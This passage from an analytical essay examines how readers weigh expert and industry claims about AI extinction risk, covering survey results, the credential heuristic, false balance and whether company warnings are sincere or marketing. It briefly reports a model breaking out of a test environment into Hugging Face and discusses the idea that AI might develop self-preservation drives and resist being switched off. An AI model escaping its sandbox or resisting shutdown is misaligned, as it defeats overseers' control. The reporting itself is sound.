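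Vicsek and colleagues point out that a frame's effect depends on people's education, values, experience of the subject and general outlook. A reader who distrusts technology companies may finish a glowing product story more suspicious than before. People also choose their newspapers. If readers of right-biased outlets turned out to worry more about extinction, the coverage might have worried them, they might have picked outlets that suited their existing worries, or editors might have been responding to their audience.

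It is equally hard to tell from a count whether readers hear too much or too little about a risk. Misinformation appears in 46% of the academic papers behind the risk classification that Allaham and colleagues used, and malicious use in 71%. Comparing these figures with news coverage shows where journalists and academics differ in emphasis, but not how probable a harm is. Giving loss of control 7% of articles about harm may be too much if it is very unlikely, and is far too little if it is likely.

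To find out how an article affects beliefs, researchers have to control who reads it. In a survey experiment, they give different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers, so the difference can't come from people's choice of newspaper. Content analyses help researchers design these experiments by showing which sources and frames readers are likely to see outside the experiment.

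## Credentials and disagreement among experts

Reporters usually introduce experts by their titles, and many readers decide whom to believe from the title alone. This habit, the credential heuristic, has three steps. A reader notices a professorship, a prize or a senior post, infers that its holder is competent, and then assumes that this competence covers the claim in the article. The first step rarely goes wrong, because anyone can check who won a Nobel Prize. The second is fairly safe too, because universities vet the computer science professors they appoint. Most mistakes come at the third step, which requires knowing what the credential certifies and whether the claim falls within it.

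On the BBC programme *Newsnight*, the American senator Bernie Sanders said that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves warn of extinction (Ball, 2026). He pointed to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball objects that Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists. Ball adds that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind and another Nobel laureate, dismays people who develop drugs by forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. A reader who believes Hinton's warning because of his prize has the same reason to believe Hassabis's forecast.

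Hinton's prize is good evidence that he understands how neural networks learn. Whether AI will cause human extinction also depends on what future systems will be able to do, how companies and governments will respond, and whether anyone will notice a failure in time to correct it. Skill at building AI helps people predict some of these things but hardly helps with the others.

### Builders as forecasters

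The largest body of evidence on how AI researchers forecast comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

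AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is asked. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, some respondents were asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by a real difference between the two questions. Grace and colleagues suggest that the earlier questions may have influenced the answers, since the second group first considered particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Answers to the question about tasks also varied with its format. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave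 probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

If researchers who build AI are not the right experts, it isn't obvious who is. No university awards a recognised degree in forecasting the effects of advanced AI. In the journal version of their survey, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared their results with a 2022 study in which Karger and others asked several kinds of expert how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, though there were only 15 of them. Each group could plausibly be the relevant experts, but their median answers differ by up to a factor of about twelve.

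Hinton and Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, are the simplest example of the same difficulty. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that when *Newsnight* asked Hinton about an estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, he called it "not unreasonable". LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero. They also disagree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across all kinds of tasks, will arrive. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists Hinton as expecting it between 2028 and 2030, and LeCun as expecting it between 2040 and 2050 or later.

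A reader who gives equal weight to Hinton's and LeCun's Turing Awards ends up where they started, because a cue that doubles the odds and a cue that halves them cancel out. Hinton's Nobel Prize adds little, because it rewarded much the same work as his Turing Award. Bengio, who said in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of catastrophe, adds more by agreeing with Hinton, though less than a stranger would, since the two have moved in the same small circle for decades. LeCun belongs to that circle too, so his dissent suggests that the technical knowledge the three men share doesn't settle the question.

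### What the experts disagree about

Severin Field, then a fellow on a Cambridge research programme in AI safety, surveyed people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning to find out what divides experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the results. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field wrote to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers, most of them from Field's own programme.

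Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first view, AI is a controllable tool, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who held the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner.

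These are clusters of opinions, not two separate camps of people. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, but a reporter looking for a believer and a sceptic would probably not interview anyone who does.

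Field also tested how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety: the alignment problem, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition. Scalable oversight means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition, the most specialised of the four, is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

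| Concept | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is central to the argument that AI might resist control, so it matters that most of these experts could not have explained it. But the finding is easy to exaggerate, and Field does so in his abstract, where he writes that only 21% had heard of the idea. In fact, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Experts also had gaps outside safety. About 41% had either never heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning, or had only heard of them, and safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about such topics. What experts know depends on their speciality, which a newspaper reader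 can't learn from a title such as "AI researcher".

Respondents who knew the concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. He calls the link strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was a modest −0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. It is also unclear which causes the other. Reading about alignment may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it, since those who quickly dismissed the subject would have had no reason to learn its vocabulary.

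### How one survey produced several headlines

In January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from the AI Impacts survey. Every respondent first had to assume that machines would one day be able to outperform humans at every task, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

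| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

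The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. If it is 5%, at least half the respondents gave 5% or more, and at least half gave 5% or less. Many journalists report it the first way, though the second is equally true and sounds much calmer. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very large answers.

Suppose ten researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14.3%, close to the real figures for the next hundred years. If the most worried researcher moved from 60% to 90%, the mean would rise to 17.3% but the median would not change. From the original answers, a reporter could write that experts put the risk at 14%, that the typical expert puts it at 5%, that four in ten see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, or that six in ten put the risk at 5% or lower. All four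 headlines would be accurate, although nobody in the group thinks the chance is 14%. None of them would mention that the answers range from zero to 60%, which is the most important fact about the group.

Writers choose differently among real figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean of 14.4% for a question whose median was 5%, though it adds that individual estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty. Pillay (2024) wrote in *TIME* that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research, but the share who wanted society to give it more priority was 70%.

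The group asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher estimates than the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general. This is logically odd, because the general category includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely. The same thing had happened in the 2022 survey. Naming a way for extinction to happen seems to have made it easier to believe in.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought that almost any answer to those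 questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that respondents were doing careful risk analysis. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that somebody ought to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern. Her fuller answer, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, is that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people worried about AI had no special reason to accept. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%.

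Grace's reply largely answers the suspicion that activists swamped the survey, but it is less effective against Dietterich's complaints. His complaint about assumptions applies to the question on long-run outcomes but not to the three direct questions, which don't include those assumptions and produced similar medians. His complaint about careless answers remains unanswered, and one of Grace's best arguments supports it. If people who have barely thought about the subject also say 5%, respondents may be choosing that number because it seems a reasonable answer for an unlikely disaster. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are rough, but as Grace argues, even rough forecasts refute the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

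For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked each to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, while 4% named alignment and control, 9% misinformation and 11% malicious use. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answered her title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

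The London survey's open-ended question measures priorities, so it can't show how many researchers would call extinction a serious possibility if asked. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a near certainty of mass misinformation may well name misinformation as the greater worry. The London and AI Impacts surveys are therefore compatible, and a reader who sees only one headline will get a badly incomplete idea of the field. The London survey is also weaker evidence about researchers in general, since its final sample was about 4% of the people invited, compared with 15% for AI Impacts.

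### Quoting both sides of a split field

The standard evidence that quoting one expert from each side can mislead readers comes from climate news. *Balance as Bias* (Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles about global warming published in four large American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In just over half, journalists gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Scientific assessments over that period increasingly supported the first view, so equal attention gave readers a false idea of what scientists thought.

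The charge of false balance needs a benchmark of this kind, and AI has none for the question readers care about most. Grace and colleagues themselves report a lack of apparent consensus on the future of AI, and experts don't come close to agreeing on a probability of extinction. A critic who says that LeCun or Hinton gets too much space has to know how much each deserves, and the surveys can't supply that.

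*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe that needs addressing. Its evidence includes the 38% of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but the other 62% did not. It also cites the hundreds of prominent people who signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures show that the concern is respectable, but they don't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

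On narrower questions, experts agree enough that a reporter could reasonably be accused of false balance. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, so a report that presented researchers as evenly split on its value would mislead readers. So would an article that presented them as evenly split over whether AI does more harm than good. In the London survey, 87% said that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% said that the risks were greater.

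Pairing Hinton with LeCun can also mislead by suggesting that researchers are either confident optimists or confident pessimists, even if each man gets the space he deserves. The typical researcher is unsure, and unsure people give less interesting quotations. In the AI Impacts survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and nearly half of those who leaned towards good outcomes still put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5% or more.

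### Ball's case against industry forecasters

Ball argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on its future. He is disputing the usual defence of quoting people who build AI, which is that they know it best. He wrote in September and October 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Ball accepts that both were sincere, but objects that reporters never asked what the two had learned in their jobs that bore on the claim.

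When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and got into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball points out that any newspaper reader could have told that story. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who works outside the company, drew a different lesson from the incident, noting that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball also says that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached his figure.

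Ball also thinks the industry damages its members' judgement. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that people in those companies now believe it. People who believe this myth will overestimate AI's power, whether they expect AI to cure every disease or to kill everyone. The disciplines that could correct them, such as cognitive science, are outside the industry.

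A defender of the insiders can accept much of this. If Coxon's argument used only public facts, his employer's name adds nothing to it. In Bayesian terms, the name has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But Ball's claim that industry experience makes a warning less credible requires a ratio below 1, meaning that insiders are more likely to issue such warnings when they are false than when they are true. He offers a plausible reason why this might happen but no comparison to show that it does.

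Comparisons of researchers in industry and academia give little support to Ball's argument that AI companies breed a delusion about risk. AI Impacts found a median risk of at least 5% in both groups, but such a delusion should have produced a visible gap between them. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, though there were only about 18 industry respondents. Ball could answer that academics who publish at the same conferences share the same culture, and neither survey rules that out. His argument would then apply to AI researchers in general, including LeCun and other sceptics, so readers would have to discount the reassurances as well as the warnings.

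Developers also have evidence that outsiders lack, including how their unreleased models behave, so reporters have good reason to keep interviewing them and to press them on what they have seen. Ball is right that journalists often fail to distinguish evidence, such as an insider's description of an unpublished test, from opinion, such as a percentage offered without an argument.

### Experiments on titles and stated agreement

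Published experiments measuring how much credentials affect belief in AI risk claims are hard to find. Such an experiment could show randomly assigned groups the same warning about AI and change only the speaker's title or the share of experts said to agree. The Missouri study of exam reform suggests that an impressive source should matter most to people who feel they have little at stake, but the closest tests of public reactions to scientists concern climate change and economics.

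Telling people about an expert consensus changes what they think experts believe. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, but their own belief and worry rose much less. Nobody could honestly write an equivalent message about extinction from AI, because experts have no comparable consensus on it.

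Derek Koehler's experiments come closer to the situation of someone reading about AI. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), he gave participants the actual tally of expert opinion on various economic questions. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from questions on which they were split, even though they had also seen the tally. If this carries over to AI, an article that reports the surveys accurately could still make it harder for readers to judge how much experts agree if it also quotes one expert on each side.

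Credentials don't persuade everyone equally. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed Americans fictional scientists with distinguished careers and randomly varied whether each one described a risk as high or low. Participants were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when his conclusion suited their cultural values. They were partly judging the credentials by the claim, the reverse of the credential heuristic. The effect may be weaker for AI, where the political sides are less settled. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society in October 2025.

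Eom and colleagues also grouped their 2,519 respondents by deference to scientists, meaning how much they trusted science and thought scientists should have a say in public decisions. Support for AI research rose with deference, from 50% in the lowest group to 59% in the middle group and 75% in the highest. The share who saw AI as very or extremely risky showed no such trend, at 53%, 44% and 48%. These are correlations, so they can't show what deference causes. The pattern does fit what people who defer to scientists will hear from them, which is broad support for AI research but no agreed view of how dangerous AI is.

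## Company ties: inside knowledge or self-interest

A professor's title gives readers a reason to believe her, while an AI company employee's job gives them reasons both to believe and to doubt her. The employee has worked with systems that outsiders haven't seen, so she may know something they don't. But she also earns her living from a business that sells those systems, so her warning may be partly marketing. Judging a claim by the speaker's employer or funder is called the affiliation heuristic, and two people who use it can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact.

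Both conclusions have some support. A September 2026 Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, points out that staff at the big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on later models months ahead. Some of these employees also hold shares worth millions of dollars.

### Biased knowledge and biased reporting

People who distrust a speaker with a stake in an issue may think that she has a distorted view of the facts, or that she sees them well enough but slants what she says. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) separated these possibilities in an experiment about a polluted river. Participants read about an invented small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. Major changes risked financial trouble for the company, while gradual ones risked ruining the river permanently. The description left readers neutral.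 Readers then saw a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who argued for protecting the river.

The speech argued for the same policy every time, but the experimenters varied the lawyer's background and audience. He had a history with either environmental interests or industry, and he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and people who made their living from tourism.

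If the lawyer has a history with environmentalists, readers may suspect what the experimenters called a knowledge bias, meaning that he believes what he says but his past has given him a lopsided picture. If he is speaking to environmentalists, readers may suspect a reporting bias, meaning that he is telling his audience what it wants to hear. According to the summary in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), readers found the speech less persuasive in both cases, but they thought the lawyer with the environmental past was sincere and the one with the friendly audience was not. When the speech went against his past or his audience, readers couldn't explain it by either, so they attributed it more to the facts of the case.

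An AI company's employee can have both biases. She may have a knowledge bias if she has spent years among colleagues who all expect superintelligence, and a reporting bias if her company is about to sell shares to the public. People who argue about AI companies often confuse the two, and much of their argument is mistaken as a result, because proof that an insider believes what she says rules out only reporting bias.

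### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a claim that seems to harm the person who makes it. In the classic experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), students read an interview in which a criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him. But he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts. Readers could see that he had nothing to gain, so his low standing no longer mattered.

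Wood lists nine studies with broadly similar results, the earliest from 1942, though she adds that the predicted effects did not always appear. In her own experiment, 288 women students read an interview with a fellow student who argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side opposite to the reader's. Some readers already knew that he was strongly for or against free speech. They rated him as clearly less biased when his view on pornography clashed with his view on free speech. But the effect on their own opinions was only marginally significant, and Wood reports opposite directions for it in her results section and her discussion.

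The same students remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he took a position they didn't expect from him. Wood argued that they had found a quick reason to trust him and so paid less attention to what he said. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken, on topics students had more reason to care about, such as their job prospects, found the reverse. So it isn't clear how readers respond when an AI engineer tells them that her own product could kill them. They may pay closer attention to her reasons because the subject matters to them, or they may take her apparent sacrifice as proof and ignore her reasons.

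A listener who knows the direction of a speaker's bias can correct for it instead of dismissing the speaker entirely. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value hypothetical used cars based on estimates from sources who had examined them. The sources differed in mechanical expertise, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or neutral. If the seller's friend is a skilled mechanic, a sensible buyer will still use his estimate but adjust it downward. This is easy with cars because everyone knows that sellers want high prices. To make the same kind of adjustment to a warning about AI, a reader has to know whether AI companies gain or lose by frightening people.

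### Who might buy a frightening product

The criminal in the 1966 experiment had one obvious interest, but an AI company has to please customers, investors, employees and legislators, and a statement that puts off one group may attract another.

Some people interpret warnings of AI catastrophe as marketing, with investors as a central audience. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies that absorb so much capital have to be selling something enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock-market flotations on the scale of a trillion dollars. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, does not accuse anyone of lying. He writes that the risk may be real and the warnings may still help the sale, "intentional or not".

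The idea that fear of a technology can help the company selling it is older than the current AI boom. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that a company selling fearsome power needn't worry about scaring off customers. It also recalls Joseph Bernstein's argument that critics who blamed Facebook for Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 election helped the company's pitch to advertisers, since a platform that could swing an election could presumably sell products too.

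Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the word to warnings from inside Anthropic, while granting that the people who issue them are sincere. Researchers may describe a model as having a goal because the description predicts its output, but he thinks they then mistakenly treat the goal as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on. He is accusing them of biased knowledge, and whether he is right depends on a technical argument about what language models are. Calling the warnings criti-hype doesn't settle that argument, because a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates AI's power, and a reader has to know that it does before applying the label.

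Two other charges concern politics. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers it a more immediate danger that the people building AI will decide how the law governs them. A company could profit from that if new rules were too expensive for smaller rivals. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argues that talk of extinction is convenient for them whatever they believe. Researchers have run experiments to test whether such talk draws concern away from present harms.

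The strongest objection to all this is that frightening people looks like terrible marketing. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a microwave salesman who mentions that his product will leave customers unable to work and might kill them. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI gives Smith some support. It found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, in advertisements where AI organises book clubs and writes children's fan letters. If danger sold subscriptions, one would expect some of the companies' advertising to mention it.

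The warnings also seem to hurt AI companies politically. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) reports that several chief executives privately admit they fear a "ban AI" movement by 2028, and it cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. After the September warnings, even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator known for wanting to beat China in AI, said that guardrails were needed. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the same days.

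These drawbacks rule out the simplest version of the marketing explanation, that fear is good for business with everyone. Axios suggests a narrower version, in which the warnings attract investors and business customers but put off everybody else, because they imply that only a few companies can build such a technology safely. Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei has warned about AI for years, raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. That shows little on its own, but it would support the narrower version if companies with calmer chief executives had more trouble raising money from the same investors. Nobody in this dispute offers that comparison.

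Some company heads have instead played down the risks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called fears of human extinction a distraction, according to Fortune's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction* (2023). Yann LeCun, who also says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reports that the executives who once told Congress how frightening AI was are now telling people to calm down. Reassurance can also protect sales, so a reader who dismisses Amodei because of his interests should treat Gomez and LeCun the same way.

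Axios writes that, for AI companies, "almost every version of the pitch sounds suspicious". When they promise that today's AI will transform lives, people compare the promise with the chatbot that helps with their e-mails, and when they warn that future AI could be catastrophic, people ask why they are racing to build it. The companies are partly responsible for this suspicion, because warning about a technology while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it is odd and calls for an explanation. But readers who would be suspicious whatever a company said learn nothing about AI from their suspicion.

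### Evidence of sincerity

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes the fullest case that the warnings are sincere. He relies partly on how early Amodei voiced his concerns. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a 62-page debate with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about companies racing each other and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

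The date when a company head first voiced concern about AI helps readers judge sincerity, because a marketing plan can't begin before there is anything to market. Suppose that 40% of sincerely worried company heads left some public record of their worry from before they had a company, compared with 5% of those who took up the subject to sell AI. A record like Amodei's would then have a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of sincerity, and a reader who began at even odds should end at 8 to 1, or about 89%. These percentages are guesses, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would bring the ratio down to 1.

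The dates are less helpful for judging OpenAI as a company, because warnings about AI came before its products but were also part of its pitch from the start. Jacobin notes that fear of dangerous AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to Google's DeepMind, and that Elon Musk, an early backer, kept repeating that AI could make humanity extinct.

Private remarks are better evidence than podcast remarks because there are no customers to impress. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley showed executives a plan to avert a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of AI laboratories. He recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise money and win. If talk of danger had been a way to raise money, Brockman should have liked his plan.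 However, this is one man's memory of a meeting, and it suggests that people in the same company had different motives.

The other good evidence is a costly signal, meaning an act too expensive for an insincere person to want to imitate. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Marketing would not require employees to risk or give up this much money, and someone who only wanted to raise the share price would have kept the shares. An employee who gives the same warning but stays in the job may be just as sincere, but hasn't provided this evidence.

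When people give up money or a job to warn about AI, they show conviction, but that is little evidence that they are right, because people also sacrifice fortunes for mistaken causes. Readers also hear disproportionately from the most worried employees. Alexander counts dozens of people who have left AI companies to raise the alarm, but the companies employ thousands, and those who think things are going fairly well have no reason to resign in public.

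Alexander also argues that experts with no company ties are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is evidence against the idea that company pay produces the belief, but we learn less from it about why a chief executive voices the belief in a particular week. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Alexander presents as unaffiliated, worked at Google until 2023.

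Alexander calls the corporate-plot theories "clearly false". That is a fair response to the claim that executives invented a story they don't believe, but it is too strong as a response to Serazio, Seymour or Lennard, whose arguments don't depend on executives lying.

A company's lobbying could help show whether its warnings are sincere or marketing. A company using warnings as marketing should support rules that burden smaller rivals and lobby against those that bind itself, while a frightened company should accept the limits that cost it most. Drafts of investor presentations would show whether companies present extinction risk as a selling point or leave it in the small print. The timing of warnings is much weaker evidence than it looks. The large AI companies are nearly always raising money, so a warning shortly before a funding round is about as likely to come from a sincere executive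 as from a cynical one.

### What sincerity is worth

Even if the evidence convinced a reader that an insider was sincere, how much more the reader should believe the warning would depend on how well insiders can tell real danger from imagined danger.

Suppose a reader gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. A marketer would issue the warning whether or not it was true, so a warning from a known marketer wouldn't change the reader's estimate. A sincere insider who can barely tell whether the danger is real might issue the warning in 60% of cases where it is and 40% where it isn't. For a sincere insider with real insight, those figures might be 80% and 20%. The table shows the reader's estimate after hearing the warning, first if the speaker is equally likely to be a marketer or a sincere insider, and then if the speaker is certainly sincere.

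| Sincere insiders' ability to judge the danger | Speaker may be a marketer | Speaker is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (60% and 40%) | 22% | 27% |
| Good (80% and 20%) | 27% | 50% |

Whether insiders' motives are suspect makes a difference of about five percentage points if they judge the danger poorly, and more than twenty if they judge it well. Commentators have focused mostly on motives, which are easier to write about, but the larger uncertainty is whether working at an AI company teaches anyone to forecast a catastrophe. Ball doubts that it does.

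It also follows that a company's bad motives can't make the danger unreal. At worst, they make its warnings worthless as evidence, which leaves the reader at 20%. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point and asks readers to evaluate the arguments instead of executives' schemes. The logic is right, but the advice is less useful to a reader who can't follow the arguments, and it comes from people who are selling a book on the subject.

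### What polls say about trust

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 45% of adults had no trust at all in them, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and only 3% had a lot. This distrust predates the September warnings. In August, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which people distrusted both the technology and the executives promoting it. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain said they weren't fans of the AI giants.

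In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a worry that several of the companies' leaders have voiced. Since 74% distrusted those leaders, at least 47% of Americans must both distrust them and share the worry. One might expect less concern if people judged warnings mainly by affiliation.

People may have got the worry from another source, such as a senator, a scientist or a film. Their distrust of AI executives may also make the warning more believable, if they think reckless people are building something dangerous. Quinnipiac's question did not distinguish between trusting someone to tell the truth and trusting them to act well.

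A survey with open-ended answers comes closer to separating inside knowledge from self-interest. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults gave spoken answers in March and April. One question quoted Elon Musk's statements that AI is a fundamental risk to civilisation and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether respondents trusted him to manage that risk. Many took his warnings seriously, but a majority didn't trust him to do anything about the risk. Several brought up, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most to manage it. Musk is a poor stand-in for AI executives in general, though, because people already have strong feelings about him. The survey found that views of his chatbot, Grok, depended mostly on views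 of him.

The same survey has a rare example of the public responding to a company that acted against its own interests. Interviewers told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted the company. People in both parties praised Anthropic, and some counted the blacklisting in its favour. The description was not neutral, since few people like mass surveillance, so respondents may have been praising the policy more than the sacrifice.

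### Experiments that change the source

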